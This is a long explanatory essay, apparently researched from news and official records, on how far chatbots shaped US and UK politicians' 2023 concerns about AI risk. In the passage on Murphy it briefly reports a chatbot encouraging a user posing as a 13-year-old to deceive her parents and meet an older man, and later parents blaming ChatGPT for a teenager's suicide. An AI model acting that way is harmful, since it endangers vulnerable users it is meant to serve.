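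Buchanan gave Klein another comparison, to early American railroads, which the staff had discussed with Biden. The railroads had many fatal accidents, and people were reluctant to travel on them. Better brakes, signals that kept trains apart and standard track widths made the railroads safer, which he argued helped them grow. Prabhakar and Buchanan both described a useful product that people would trust more once it was safe. Officials could have made this reasonable case for regulation without using a chatbot or believing that AI might cause human extinction.

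Sullivan gave a darker warning, but only later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which drew on a phone call he made with three days left in the job, reports his warning that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States won the race to develop it. In an interview that August, he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into security, economic, social and existential ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach*.

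In June 2023, Diamond described Sullivan's team as working on cybersecurity and on international rules with the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Sullivan may already have been worried about extinction then, but his 2025 warnings are weak evidence of that, because by the time he gave them he had received another year and a half of briefings and seen much more capable models.

Sullivan and Buchanan also worried that private companies were developing AI outside the government, a concern that had little to do with how chatbots behaved. Sullivan told Axios that this made AI different from atomic weapons, space technology and the early internet. Buchanan made the same point to Klein two months later. He said that when the Defense Department paid for a technology, the government came to understand it and could influence its direction, but that with AI it had neither advantage by default.

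They had worked together for years, so their agreement isn't surprising. Still, this worry is more believable as a reason because the administration adopted a policy that fits it closely. The 2023 executive order required the leading companies to share their safety test results, and Buchanan said this was partly to help the government understand where the technology was going.

### Did officials see GPT-4 before its release?

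At least one member of Biden's cabinet probably saw GPT-4 before its release. Henshall (2024), in *How U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is navigating America's AI future*, reported for TIME that OpenAI's leaders previewed it to Raimondo in February 2023, a month before it came out. She used it to write a speech, which she said was "alarmingly close" to her own prose.

Raimondo tried the model herself, so this is stronger evidence of direct contact than most of what journalists reported about Biden. But writing a speech in her style required much the same skill as writing the Springsteen-style song that staff later showed the president. She could have concluded from the speech that the model was a good mimic without learning much about how dangerous it was.

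She also told Henshall in May 2024, "None of it was shocking to me". He placed the quotation just after describing how ChatGPT's popularity had brought AI to Washington's attention, so "it" probably refers to the whole boom, not only GPT-4. A cabinet secretary in charge of technology policy has some reason to want to seem unsurprised. But Henshall added that the pace of progress over the following year had startled her.

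Some members of Congress may have had an even earlier look at GPT-4. *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (The New York Times, 2023) reports that Altman answered questions and "previewed" the model in January, at an off-the-record breakfast for lawmakers organized by the Aspen Institute, a non-profit. He told them that the new model had better security features. It is unclear from the article whether he demonstrated the model or only described it.

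Neither report describes anyone showing GPT-4 at the White House before its public release. The New York Times reported that Altman had talked about AI with Harris and cabinet members there, but not that he had shown them GPT-4. The Oval Office demonstration took place after the release.

### Companies and privately funded advisers

OpenAI's leaders gave Raimondo her early look at GPT-4, and companies may have influenced the White House in less visible ways too. Buchanan told Klein that the AI companies had mainly told him to "get ready for this", because powerful systems were coming much sooner than the government thought. He said they did little to lobby him for particular policies. They hadn't known that the executive order would require them to share their test results, and some of them disliked it.

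Altman was more specific before Congress, where he proposed licences for AI and a new agency to regulate it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told The New York Times that the company and OpenAI had coordinated their messages before the White House meeting of 4 May. This doesn't contradict Buchanan, since companies can agree on a general warning without asking for a particular rule. But a warning that AI will soon be extremely powerful also advertises those companies' products. An official who heard it and then saw ChatGPT work might easily have credited the chatbot with convincing them, even though the companies had helped.

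Klein said in introducing his March 2025 interview with Buchanan that Buchanan had no connection to an AI company. By his ChinaTalk interview late that year, Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other companies, which he disclosed. His account of the earlier years is still useful, especially where he had published his views at the time, but he now has a professional interest in the companies whose warnings he described.

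Politico's report on the network of AI advisers described another influence, which the staff hadn't mentioned to Diamond. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had long worried that future AI might threaten human survival. The fellows worked in Congress, at think tanks and in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Politico didn't name any in the White House, so the fellows' influence can't explain much of what Zients or Prabhakar did.

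Two former White House officials, Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott, are more relevant. Matheny oversaw the Biden administration's policy on technology and national security, and Alstott worked alongside him. Matheny had earlier been the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. By the spring of 2023, both men were at the RAND Corporation, another think tank that received Open Philanthropy grants. Their careers show that people with close ties to the funder held influential White House jobs before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject.

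Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the organization hadn't played an active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said many of the groups it funded didn't share its concerns about catastrophe, and he denied that money motivated its work. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship didn't pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risks. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said there that it valued a range of views.

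This doesn't prove that Matheny or Alstott took their opinions from a funder, since people who already worry about a problem often look for work at organizations that study it. The grants could help explain why the White House had staff who knew about advanced AI, and perhaps why some of them took extreme risks seriously. They explain the timing less well, because Open Philanthropy had been funding the Georgetown centre since 2019 and Matheny had left the White House before Zients became chief of staff.

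## What did senators and other members of Congress say about meeting chatbots?

White House staff mostly described the president's reaction, while members of Congress described their own in posts, hearings and letters, so there is more first-person evidence about members of Congress. But they were also performing for an audience, and a senator who brings up ChatGPT may be explaining what worried him or may just want people to listen.

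In some statements, members cite something a chatbot did as a reason to worry. In others, they use the chatbot to dramatize a view they already held, or mention it only to identify the technology they mean. One speech can do all three. Only citing the chatbot as a reason suggests that it changed the member's mind, though using it to dramatize a view does show that someone in the office had used one.

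### Chris Murphy and the chemistry post

On 26 March 2023, twelve days after GPT-4 came out, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, posted on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had built this into the model or programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". He warned at the end that something was coming and that "we aren't ready". Gizmodo (2023) reproduced the whole post.

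The chatbot was plainly one of his reasons, since the post contains no other evidence. That evidence was mostly wrong, and AI researchers quickly told him so. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called his description "dangerously misinformed" and said every sentence was incorrect. She wrote soon afterwards, in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, that she wished she had been more polite, but she didn't withdraw the criticism.

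She mainly objected to the idea that ChatGPT had decided anything. Developers train a model like this by having it predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and they adjust it when its predictions are poor. Much of that text was about chemistry. A model that gets better at predicting what chemists write will usually get better at answering chemistry questions too, but the model doesn't choose the subject. ChatGPT also didn't make its knowledge available to anyone. As the linguist Emily Bender told Gizmodo, it answers the public's questions because OpenAI gave it an interface for doing so.

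Part of Murphy's post is roughly true, since nobody programmed ChatGPT to do advanced chemistry in the sense of writing out the subject's rules for it. Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything* was scathing about the post but accepted that language models can do tasks for which nobody explicitly trained them. It called this in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from the text a user gives it. Murphy was describing something slightly different, because the chemistry came from the training text, not from the user. But both cases support the more careful claim that a company can release a model without knowing everything it can do.

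Vice reported that several chemists and other scientists who replied to Murphy found ChatGPT's grasp of chemistry "superficial and often wrong". Two months later, in *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era* (2023), the University of Rochester chemical engineer Andrew White was much more optimistic about what models like GPT-4 could do for chemists. Both views could be right, since a tool can make many mistakes and still be useful to an expert who catches them.

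Some of the corrections also went too far. In a note attached to the post, Twitter users called ChatGPT "a system of averages" and denied that it was actually learning, although researchers routinely describe training as learning. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, which fairly describes the method but is a poor guide to what the system could do. The article also said that ChatGPT ran on "GPT-3.4", a model that OpenAI never released.

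Murphy responded to the criticism by accusing the researchers of trying to "terminology shame" policymakers and bully them away from regulating technology. Mitchell found this strange, because she and many of the other critics wanted the same kind of transparency and accountability from companies as he did. Murphy also said he knew AI didn't learn like a human and had been using "shorthand". That is a reasonable defence of "taught itself", but it's hard to see what "decided" could be shorthand for.

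In the same replies, he said he was worried that people were outsourcing "so many human functions" to AI, which could be disastrous. He said he wasn't talking about AI going rogue and destroying humanity. His argument about outsourcing is different from the one in his first post, and it doesn't depend on chemistry. Either the chemistry was just an example of a wider worry, or he was looking for a position that was easier to defend.

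Venkatasubramanian, the former White House adviser, also replied to Murphy on Twitter and then gave VentureBeat an interview about the post. He thought Murphy was "genuinely concerned" but had fallen for rhetoric about an alien intelligence. He wanted senators to look at harms that were already happening, such as automated decisions that led to Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white taxpayers. In the interview he spoke of a "democratization of fear" in reference to Murphy, who had got his facts wrong, and in June he repeated the idea to CNN when he talked about the White House.

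### Who told Murphy about the chemistry?

A source with close knowledge of the situation told The Daily Beast that Murphy got his claim about ChatGPT and chemistry from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology. The non-profit is best known for its warnings about social media and its part in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Nothing in Murphy's posts suggests that he had asked ChatGPT a chemistry question himself.

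A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the wording of the presentation makes the story very believable. The Singju Post has a transcript of a version that the two men gave before GPT-4's launch. They told the audience that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", and that people had discovered this only about a week earlier. They said ChatGPT was now better at research chemistry than many systems trained for that purpose. They also said that the model had had this ability all along without anyone knowing, and that more than 100 million people now had access to it. Murphy's post makes nearly the same points in nearly the same order.

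Murphy left out a caveat, though. Earlier in the talk, Tristan Harris had said he wasn't claiming that these models were "agentic", with minds and goals of their own. By using the word "decided", Murphy implied that they were. The speakers are partly to blame, because an audience that hears a machine "silently taught" itself something will probably imagine a machine with intentions.

Murphy also left out the specific harm the speakers had warned about. They had brought up chemistry because they thought people could use ChatGPT to learn how to make nerve gas from things sold at a hardware store, though they may have exaggerated what the model could do. Without that warning, readers of Murphy's post can't tell why a chatbot that can explain chemistry is more alarming than a library that stocks chemistry textbooks.

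Tristan Harris told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the talk came about after people inside the AI labs called him and Raskin in January 2023. In another interview, which The Singju Post also transcribed, he said they had interviewed the top 100 people in AI, turned what they heard into a presentation, and taken it to New York, Washington and San Francisco. So Murphy may have seen it in person.

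Tristan Harris was speaking well after the events, and he has an interest in his talk having mattered. But Venkatasubramanian, who disapproved, had described something very similar within days of Murphy's post. He complained to VentureBeat about a "show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes", and said he didn't know who was behind it. The cities match those in Harris's account, and Harris's talk did include a cloned voice. Venkatasubramanian called it an organized campaign of fear-mongering. Harris would presumably call it a warning, but people were going around Washington that March telling powerful audiences what to make of ChatGPT.

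The talk probably reached Congress by another route as well. When Gary Marcus testified alongside Altman in May, he described a system that had advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man. In Center for Humane Technology's *The Ai Dilemma*, a second transcript of the talk, one of the speakers describes posing as a 13-year-old, telling Snapchat's chatbot about a trip with a man 18 years older, and getting encouraging replies. The ages and the scenario match, so Marcus was probably describing the same test.

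So Murphy's concern did come from a chatbot in one sense, but he seems to have heard about it from campaigners, who had heard from people at the companies. He probably would not have heard the same talk a year earlier. The speakers supplied most of the warning's content, but ChatGPT explains its timing. The calls from the labs came less than two months after ChatGPT's release, and the speakers cited how quickly it had gained users as one of their main reasons for alarm.

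### Did Murphy's concern outlast the mistake?

According to the Star's *What happens when ChatGPT enters the medical field?*, Murphy went on to discuss his feelings about the technology with CT Insider, a news site in his home state, in April 2023. The same article says he claimed that ChatGPT had learned chemistry "without prompting", a phrase he hadn't written.

By 2025 Murphy had become one of the Democrats most associated with the issue, but he had different reasons. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, described a June essay in which Murphy accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people. He wrote that they were racing to release "job-killing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the work people do) and dismissed their talk of ethics as "whitewash". By then he had met executives at several of the companies, including Altman.

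Murphy told Perrigo that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it. This gives him a motive for stressing jobs that is unrelated to what he felt in March 2023, though he could still be sincere.

Still, Senator Chris Murphy's later statements, as published by his office, have a lot in common with his second argument from 2023, about outsourcing human functions. According to *AI use in classrooms needs a lot more scrutiny*, he told a Senate committee that he had seen, as a parent, how children had "outsourced critical thinking" and even friendship. *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe* covers a speech in Paris in which he spoke of threats to the economy and to Americans' "spiritual health", and said that AI would probably be bigger than the printing press. In *Murphy In Munich On AI*, the danger he describes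 is economic and cultural collapse.

Murphy's concern outlasted his mistaken claim about chemistry. The claim seems to have prompted him to speak up, but his position didn't depend on it, since he could drop it within a day and still have something to say. The chemistry may have frightened him more than he later let on, and he may have found better reasons after committing himself in public. He also had two more years of AI progress to learn from, so even if his reason for alarm in 2023 was bad, he could easily have had good ones by 2025.

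Other senators also came to worry mostly about jobs. Mark Warner of Virginia said at an Axios (2026) event that AI's economic disruption would be "exponentially bigger" than he had thought a few months earlier. He put unemployment among recent graduates at 9% and bet that it would reach 30% or 35% before 2028. His estimate changed so much in a few months that his first impression of a chatbot probably explains little of what he believes now.

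### Richard Blumenthal's cloned voice

Richard Blumenthal, Murphy's fellow senator from Connecticut, gave the most famous chatbot demonstration in Congress. At the start of the Altman hearing in May, the audience heard what sounded like Blumenthal warning that technology was outpacing regulation, while he "sat still and silent" (The Washington Times, 2023). He then told the room that neither the voice nor the words were his. Voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing.

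The Senate Judiciary Committee's published transcript also records that Blumenthal asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and that it answered that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. This answer was the "apparent reasoning" that had impressed him. A chatbot produces an explanation of its writing the same way it produces the writing, so the answer isn't reliable evidence of how ChatGPT chose the themes, but it does show that ChatGPT had picked up a fair amount about Blumenthal from its training text.

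Blumenthal used the recording as a demonstration. He had already called the hearing and invited the witnesses, so the recording can't be why he held it. He meant to show that ChatGPT could write words he might well have said himself.

Blumenthal said the thought that stayed with him was that the recording could have endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership, which would have been "really frightening". That fear has much more to do with the fake voice than with the chatbot. Anyone could have written a fake endorsement of Putin for him before ChatGPT existed, and the new danger was that listeners would hear him say it. Biden's strongest public reaction that year was also to a fake of himself, and in both cases people retelling the story could easily attribute to ChatGPT what other software had done.

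At his subcommittee's next hearing on AI, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled the imitation voice and the words "concocted by ChatGPT" together, and said that the performance had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He was describing the audience's fear, and didn't say that preparing the recording had changed his own mind.

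Blumenthal took his word for the danger partly from Altman, the head of the company that made ChatGPT. He told Altman that the prospect was "more than a little scary, to use the word" that Altman himself had used. In KTTZ's *Congress is holding hearings on how to regulate emerging AI technology* (2023), an NPR interview with Blumenthal from that morning, the host had quoted Altman as saying he was "a little bit scared" of AI and asked whether Blumenthal was too.

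Later in the hearing, in an exchange that got far less attention than the cloned voice, Blumenthal did treat a known fault in chatbots as a reason to consider independent testing. He pointed out that ChatGPT makes things up and can be a "convincing liar". That might not matter in an opening statement, he said, but ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, Bard, would also answer questions about how medicines interact, where a mistake could do serious damage. He then asked Altman whether independent laboratories should test models and publish scorecards, similar to the nutrition labels on food.

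Two years later, senators wanted to regulate chatbots themselves. CT Mirror (2025) reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy and others were backing a ban on AI chatbots for children. Parents whose children had died by suicide had spoken at a Senate hearing and at the press conference for the bill. One of them, Maria Raine, blamed ChatGPT for the death of her 16-year-old son, Adam. Blumenthal's office announced in *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* that the Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bill by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human.

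In 2025 the chatbot was clearly a reason for senators' concern about AI, and a far more serious one than anything they had said about ChatGPT's prose. But that isn't evidence of their reasons in 2023. Marcus told the May 2023 hearing that a language model seemed to have played a role in someone's decision to take their own life, but Blumenthal then asked about accuracy and jobs.

### Hawley, Durbin and the other members

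Hawley's remark that the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier was about the public's attention and is only a mention, but he did say a little more about ChatGPT. The night before, a researcher in psychiatry had told him that ChatGPT and similar models were like the invention of the internet in scale, and possibly far more significant. Hawley wondered whether the technology would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and said he didn't know. Like Murphy, he was repeating someone else's judgment of ChatGPT, though he told his listeners where he got it.

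Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, also relied on other people. He asked whether AI was a change in degree or in kind, and said the experts he had heard from suggested it was a change in kind. His example of what AI could do was sketching an idea for a website on a napkin and getting working code. This sounds like OpenAI's launch demonstration of GPT-4, in which the company turned a hand-drawn sketch into a web page. If so, the demonstration had reached Durbin as a general fact about AI, without the name of the model or the company.

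Durbin had another reason for urgency from his own committee. The week before, it had unanimously passed four bills on the abuse of children through social media, a problem he said had waited almost two decades for attention. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported that the hearing felt at times like an attempt to make up for past failures, with Blumenthal and Cory Booker of New Jersey both criticizing Congress's record.

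Two House Democrats had used ChatGPT as a ghostwriter before Blumenthal did. In January 2023, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read a short speech by ChatGPT on the House floor in support of a joint US-Israeli AI centre. The same week, Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to focus on AI. Both were demonstrations, and both came before GPT-4. They show how quickly members found out that ChatGPT could write like a politician.

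Members also met the people who made chatbots. KTTZ noted that Altman had dinner with members of the House before he testified. That September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, led a meeting between senators of both parties and the heads of the biggest technology companies. The Washington AI Network podcast said beforehand that labour leaders and civil rights advocates would attend too.

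Michael Bennet of Colorado thought Congress shouldn't judge the technology on its own. On the podcast Technically Optimistic, he argued for a regulator with enough experts to commission research from academics, for example on how the technology affects young people. He expected that Congress, acting alone, would deal with one problem and neglect the rest. His argument did not depend on having used a chatbot. Murphy's post illustrates his concern, since Murphy had no neutral body to ask whether the claim about chemistry was true.

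### The letter about extinction

Senators Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Gary Peters of Michigan raised the most extreme danger, human extinction, in a June 2023 letter to the head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates and audits for Congress. They asked for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI. New Bedford Guide's *Massachusetts Sen. Markey concerned about “injury, death, human extinction” from ChatGPT, A.I* (2023) printed their questions. Most were about ordinary matters, such as whether commercial pressure was shortening safety tests, how companies protected their models from theft, and how much energy the data centres used. In the last, they asked what was known about risks from increasingly powerful AI, "up to human extinction".

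The senators' questions are about generative AI in general, although ChatGPT is in the website's headline. The senators don't describe anything a chatbot did that made them think of extinction. The final question is about "increasingly powerful" AI, meaning systems that would come after the ones people were using. About three weeks earlier, the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction, which Altman had signed. That statement is a much more likely source for the question than anything the senators had seen a chatbot do.

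Markey and Peters were also only asking experts to find out how large the risk was, which was more cautious than Murphy had been in March. But they stated outright that generative AI was "already causing significant harm".

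## What did Sunak and his ministers say about chatbots at the time?

In 2023, British ministers mostly talked about ChatGPT as something funny or useful. None of them seems to have said in public that a chatbot had changed their mind about the risks of AI. This is based on the full texts of six speeches, a hearing with MPs and a long interview, and on reports of other remarks by Rishi Sunak, Jeremy Hunt, Michelle Donelan, Paul Scully, Viscount Camrose and Oliver Dowden. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, is vast, so one of them could have said so there in passing. The finding also excludes Chloe Smith, who ran the science and technology department for part of the year, and James Cleverly, the foreign secretary.

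### Ministers try ChatGPT

Hunt, the chancellor (Britain's finance minister), used ChatGPT in a speech on the economy in London on 27 January. The official text, *Chancellor Jeremy Hunt's speech at Bloomberg*, opens with a bland sentence about how digital technology has transformed economic life. Hunt then said he had asked ChatGPT to write his opening lines, "just like Matt", and added, "Who needs politicians when you have AI?" Matt was presumably Matt Clifford, who had spoken earlier at the event and was advising Sunak on AI by June.

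Hunt's opening was "a ChatGPT joke", as BBC News' live page (2023) labelled it, but it also suited his argument. He wanted companies to invest in Britain and help make it "the world's next Silicon Valley", and a UK Government press release presented the opening as a way to highlight technology as a growth sector. His main claim about AI was an estimate that it could make the British economy up to 10% bigger by 2030. He didn't mention any danger from it. That same month in Washington, Ted Lieu used a resolution written by ChatGPT for a different purpose, to urge Congress to pay attention to AI.

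On 15 February, Sunak and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered a chatbot's questions on camera during a visit to Imperial College London to meet clean-technology start-ups. The video appeared on Downing Street's YouTube channel, according to *AI interviews Rishi Sunak, Bill Gates* (Dixit, 2023). The questions covered technology and jobs, the best advice the two men had received, and which part of their work they would hand over to AI. Sunak chose Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which MPs question him in the House of Commons, and said it would be great if "some AI avatar" could take his place.

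The chatbot may not have been ChatGPT. Telangana Today's *ChatGPT grills Rishi Sunak, Bill Gates in an interview* (2023) says it was, but the post by Gates that it quotes mentions only "an AI chatbot", and Dixit calls it an AI platform. If it was the public version of ChatGPT, it ran on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 wasn't released until a month later.

Sunak wouldn't have learned much about AI from the interview, whichever program it was, because he only answered questions, and a human interviewer could easily have come up with the same ones. Gates, not Sunak, talked about using AI himself, to liven up his notes and to write songs and poems. The two men also met privately that day, and the account of their discussion in 10 Downing Street (2023) lists energy security, food supply and global public health, but not AI. Such accounts leave things out, but this one suggests that AI wasn't yet a subject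 Sunak's office wanted people to associate with him.

Donelan had just become science and technology secretary when she gave an interview to the Sunday Telegraph. LBC's *AI tools like ChatGPT could play role in government* (9 March 2023) reported that she called ChatGPT a "massive opportunity" and suggested that systems like it could be useful in central government.

In April, Hunt said he had asked ChatGPT whether he was a good chancellor, and it had replied that Sunak was the chancellor. When Hunt tried to correct it, it apologized and then repeated the mistake, according to HuffPost UK's *Jeremy Hunt Dismisses Fears AI Will Lead To Mass Jobs Losses* (2023). Sunak had been chancellor until July 2022, so the model had probably learned from text written while he still had the job.

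Hunt was joking again, but this time he also seems to have drawn a conclusion, saying that AI would be "totally transformative" but still had some way to go. Of the ministers' chatbot stories, this is the clearest example of one learning about AI by using it himself, in this case that it could be confidently wrong about who he was. He accepted that people could use the technology "in a bad way". But he argued, for reasons that didn't depend on having used a chatbot, that Britain couldn't opt out while countries that didn't share its values were investing so heavily, and that it had to "win the race" and then regulate cleverly.

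### Sunak cites the experts

Sunak spoke much more seriously about AI from the end of May. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, he shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* also quotes him telling broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would worry people and that he wanted to reassure them. He was responding to the statement and to the public's possible reaction to it. But he must have known of the idea before then, because the joint statement from his Downing Street meeting six days earlier mentioned "existential threats".

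A week later, in Washington, he told Sky News that he didn't want to get into "scaremongering". But he also said that "the creators themselves" had talked about risks on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics (McGrath, 2023, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*). The signatories had said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside those other dangers, which leaves open how the risks compare in size.

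On 12 June, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference, with a speech on the promise and dangers of AI. He did not mention ChatGPT, GPT-4 or any AI system he had used (Sunak 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He made his case for concern in two sentences, saying that he knew people were worried and that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about threats that ranged from harm to "our values and freedoms" to "the most extreme risks of all". He then set out the government's plans, which included spending £100 million on an expert taskforce. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to give it early or priority access to their models.

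The reporters who covered the speech added the mention of ChatGPT themselves. UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be ‘geographical home of global AI safety’* (2023) explained that the experts' warnings had come after rapid advances in "large language models like ChatGPT". This is sensible background, but a reader could easily think Sunak had said it.

Sunak also told the conference that as chancellor he had doubled the number of AI scholarships, because "even back then" he had recognized AI's potential. The only thing he described having seen recently was a letter from the 1830s in the British Library, in which Charles Babbage thanked the chancellor of the day for funding his calculating machine. But his silence about ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it might seem, because he was asking technology founders to trust "a government that gets it", and saying that a chatbot had surprised him wouldn't have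 helped.

On 4 July, Sunak answered questions about AI without a script. Greg Clark, a Conservative MP, asked him to name AI's biggest benefit and its biggest danger, according to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023). Among the benefits, Sunak mentioned a chatbot that Khan Academy, an online education non-profit, was introducing to tutor children individually. He thought it could be "transformational", particularly for disadvantaged children.

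He sorted the dangers into four groups:

- disruption to the economy and society
- misuse, such as misinformation, cyberattacks, deepfakes and images of child abuse
- "tool use", in which a model can do things in the real world by operating other systems
- "capability overhangs", which are abilities that a model already has but that nobody has discovered

Sunak said that the last of these, capability overhang, shaded into existential risk because people didn't yet understand what the models might be able to do. Chris Murphy had been trying to describe something similar in March, when he posted that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. Unlike Murphy, Sunak didn't suggest that the model had decided anything.

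This is specialists' vocabulary, and so are the possible safeguards he listed, such as licences for large training runs and disclosure before a company trains a model. He very likely got these terms from advisers, officials or the companies, whose talks with the government he called "incredibly co-operative". His answers show that by July he had been paying attention to people who knew the subject, but not why he had started.

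Sunak gave his longest public explanation in a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) doesn't mention ChatGPT, GPT-4 or his own use of AI either, but it repeatedly cites other people's warnings. He said that the government's new reports on AI, which included an assessment by the intelligence agencies, gave "a stark warning". He read out the whole extinction statement. He also said that many people working on AI would agree that companies shouldn't be "marking their own homework" on safety. He said he was acting because, when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously".

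Sunak also qualified the warnings. He called losing control of AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", said some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the comparison with pandemics as his own warning, but the article makes clear that he was quoting.

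Sunak did describe one AI system he had seen himself in the speech. That morning he had visited Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where staff were building a model that could use a picture of someone's eyes to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks, strokes or Parkinson's disease. The visit made him hopeful. He said he really wanted to give a speech about AI's opportunities, but was talking about the dangers because it was the responsible thing to do.

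In public, Sunak based his case for concern on what people had told him. That may not be what moved him, since a prime minister badly shaken by a chatbot might still prefer to quote hundreds of scientists because doing so makes a much better argument. But politicians do sometimes describe their own reactions. Four days after Sunak's speech, Biden told a White House audience how he had felt on watching a fake of himself. Sunak described no similar reaction in his speeches.

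### What other ministers relied on

Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was the most open about relying on experts. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he didn't claim to be one himself. He read out the same extinction statement in answer to anyone who thought warnings about AI were science fiction, and said governments ignored "this expert consensus" at everyone's peril. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because some experts disagreed, as Sunak acknowledged a month later.

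In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) came closest to mentioning chatbots when he said that people were "fast becoming familiar with the AI of today". He immediately added that they needed to prepare for "the AI of tomorrow". His worst fears were about systems that didn't exist yet, and he could learn only a little about those by using an existing one.

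Research Professional News reported that, after the extinction statement came out, science minister George Freeman said scientists and technology leaders were "right" to warn of AI's dangers.

Scully, the technology minister, was less receptive to these warnings. In March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. When an MP asked for the government's response, Scully (2023) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 17 April, that the industry's views were important but that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine. In June, he told a conference that AI could lead to dystopia or utopia, according to LBC's *AI has potential to create ‘dystopia or utopia’, minister says* (2023). He warned that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing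 in medical research and on climate change.

In a House of Commons speech on 29 June, published as *Artificial Intelligence*, Scully (2023) came closer than any of his colleagues to citing chatbots as a reason for the turn to AI risk. He said that the "explosion" in the use of DALL-E, Midjourney, ChatGPT and Bard showed that "we are on the cusp of a new era". Only the last two are chatbots, since DALL-E and Midjourney make images. He was talking about how many people used these tools, and he went straight on to AI's "enormous benefits". He also insisted that the March white paper was still "very much in date", which suggests that chatbots had not changed his view of the risks.

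Camrose, the minister for AI, used ChatGPT in his job. In *Why Britain’s AI minister isn’t a tech bro*, an interview from shortly before the summit, he told Fraser that he had asked it to summarize the long and complicated Online Safety Bill. He thought it was "so much better than people" at condensing large amounts of text. He was still recommending it to other members of the House of Lords, but when one decided to pay for ChatGPT instead of hiring a researcher, Camrose suggested hiring the researcher and giving them AI to work with.

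Camrose's interest in AI began long before ChatGPT. When he was about 11, he read a book his father had written about intelligent machines, and he loved the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer tries to kill a spaceship's crew. He later took university courses in AI. In the interview, he called artificial general intelligence "a very serious risk" because of forecasts about when it would arrive. Ten years earlier, he said, computer scientists would have guessed that it was at least 50 years away or would never arrive, but their estimates had since fallen a long way. Camrose himself had found ChatGPT a handy assistant, but systems like it may have helped to shorten those estimates and so influenced him partly through the experts he listened to.

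He considered fake recordings in politics the most immediate risk. He mentioned one that purported to show Keir Starmer, the leader of the opposition, abusing his staff. Psychologists had told Camrose that such a recording could affect people's opinion of someone even after they learned it was false. Biden and Richard Blumenthal also used some of their strongest language about fake recordings.

Donelan's tone changed the most. In her 30 October speech, published as *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she said it would be "foolish" to ignore what "some of the brightest minds in AI are telling us" and cited the government's reports on catastrophic risks. The AI she described seeing first-hand that month was at a company that scans fabric for recycling. At Bletchley a few days later, she told Times Radio that losing control of AI was the risk that worried her most. She called it "much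 more hypothetical" than the others but said it would have "the gravest ramifications", according to LBC's *‘Terminator-style’ loss of control is biggest AI risk, Technology Secretary says*.

When she expressed worry about loss of control in November, she cited experts' warnings and how bad the outcome would be, and didn't mention anything ChatGPT had done. Her worry was consistent with calling ChatGPT a massive opportunity in March.

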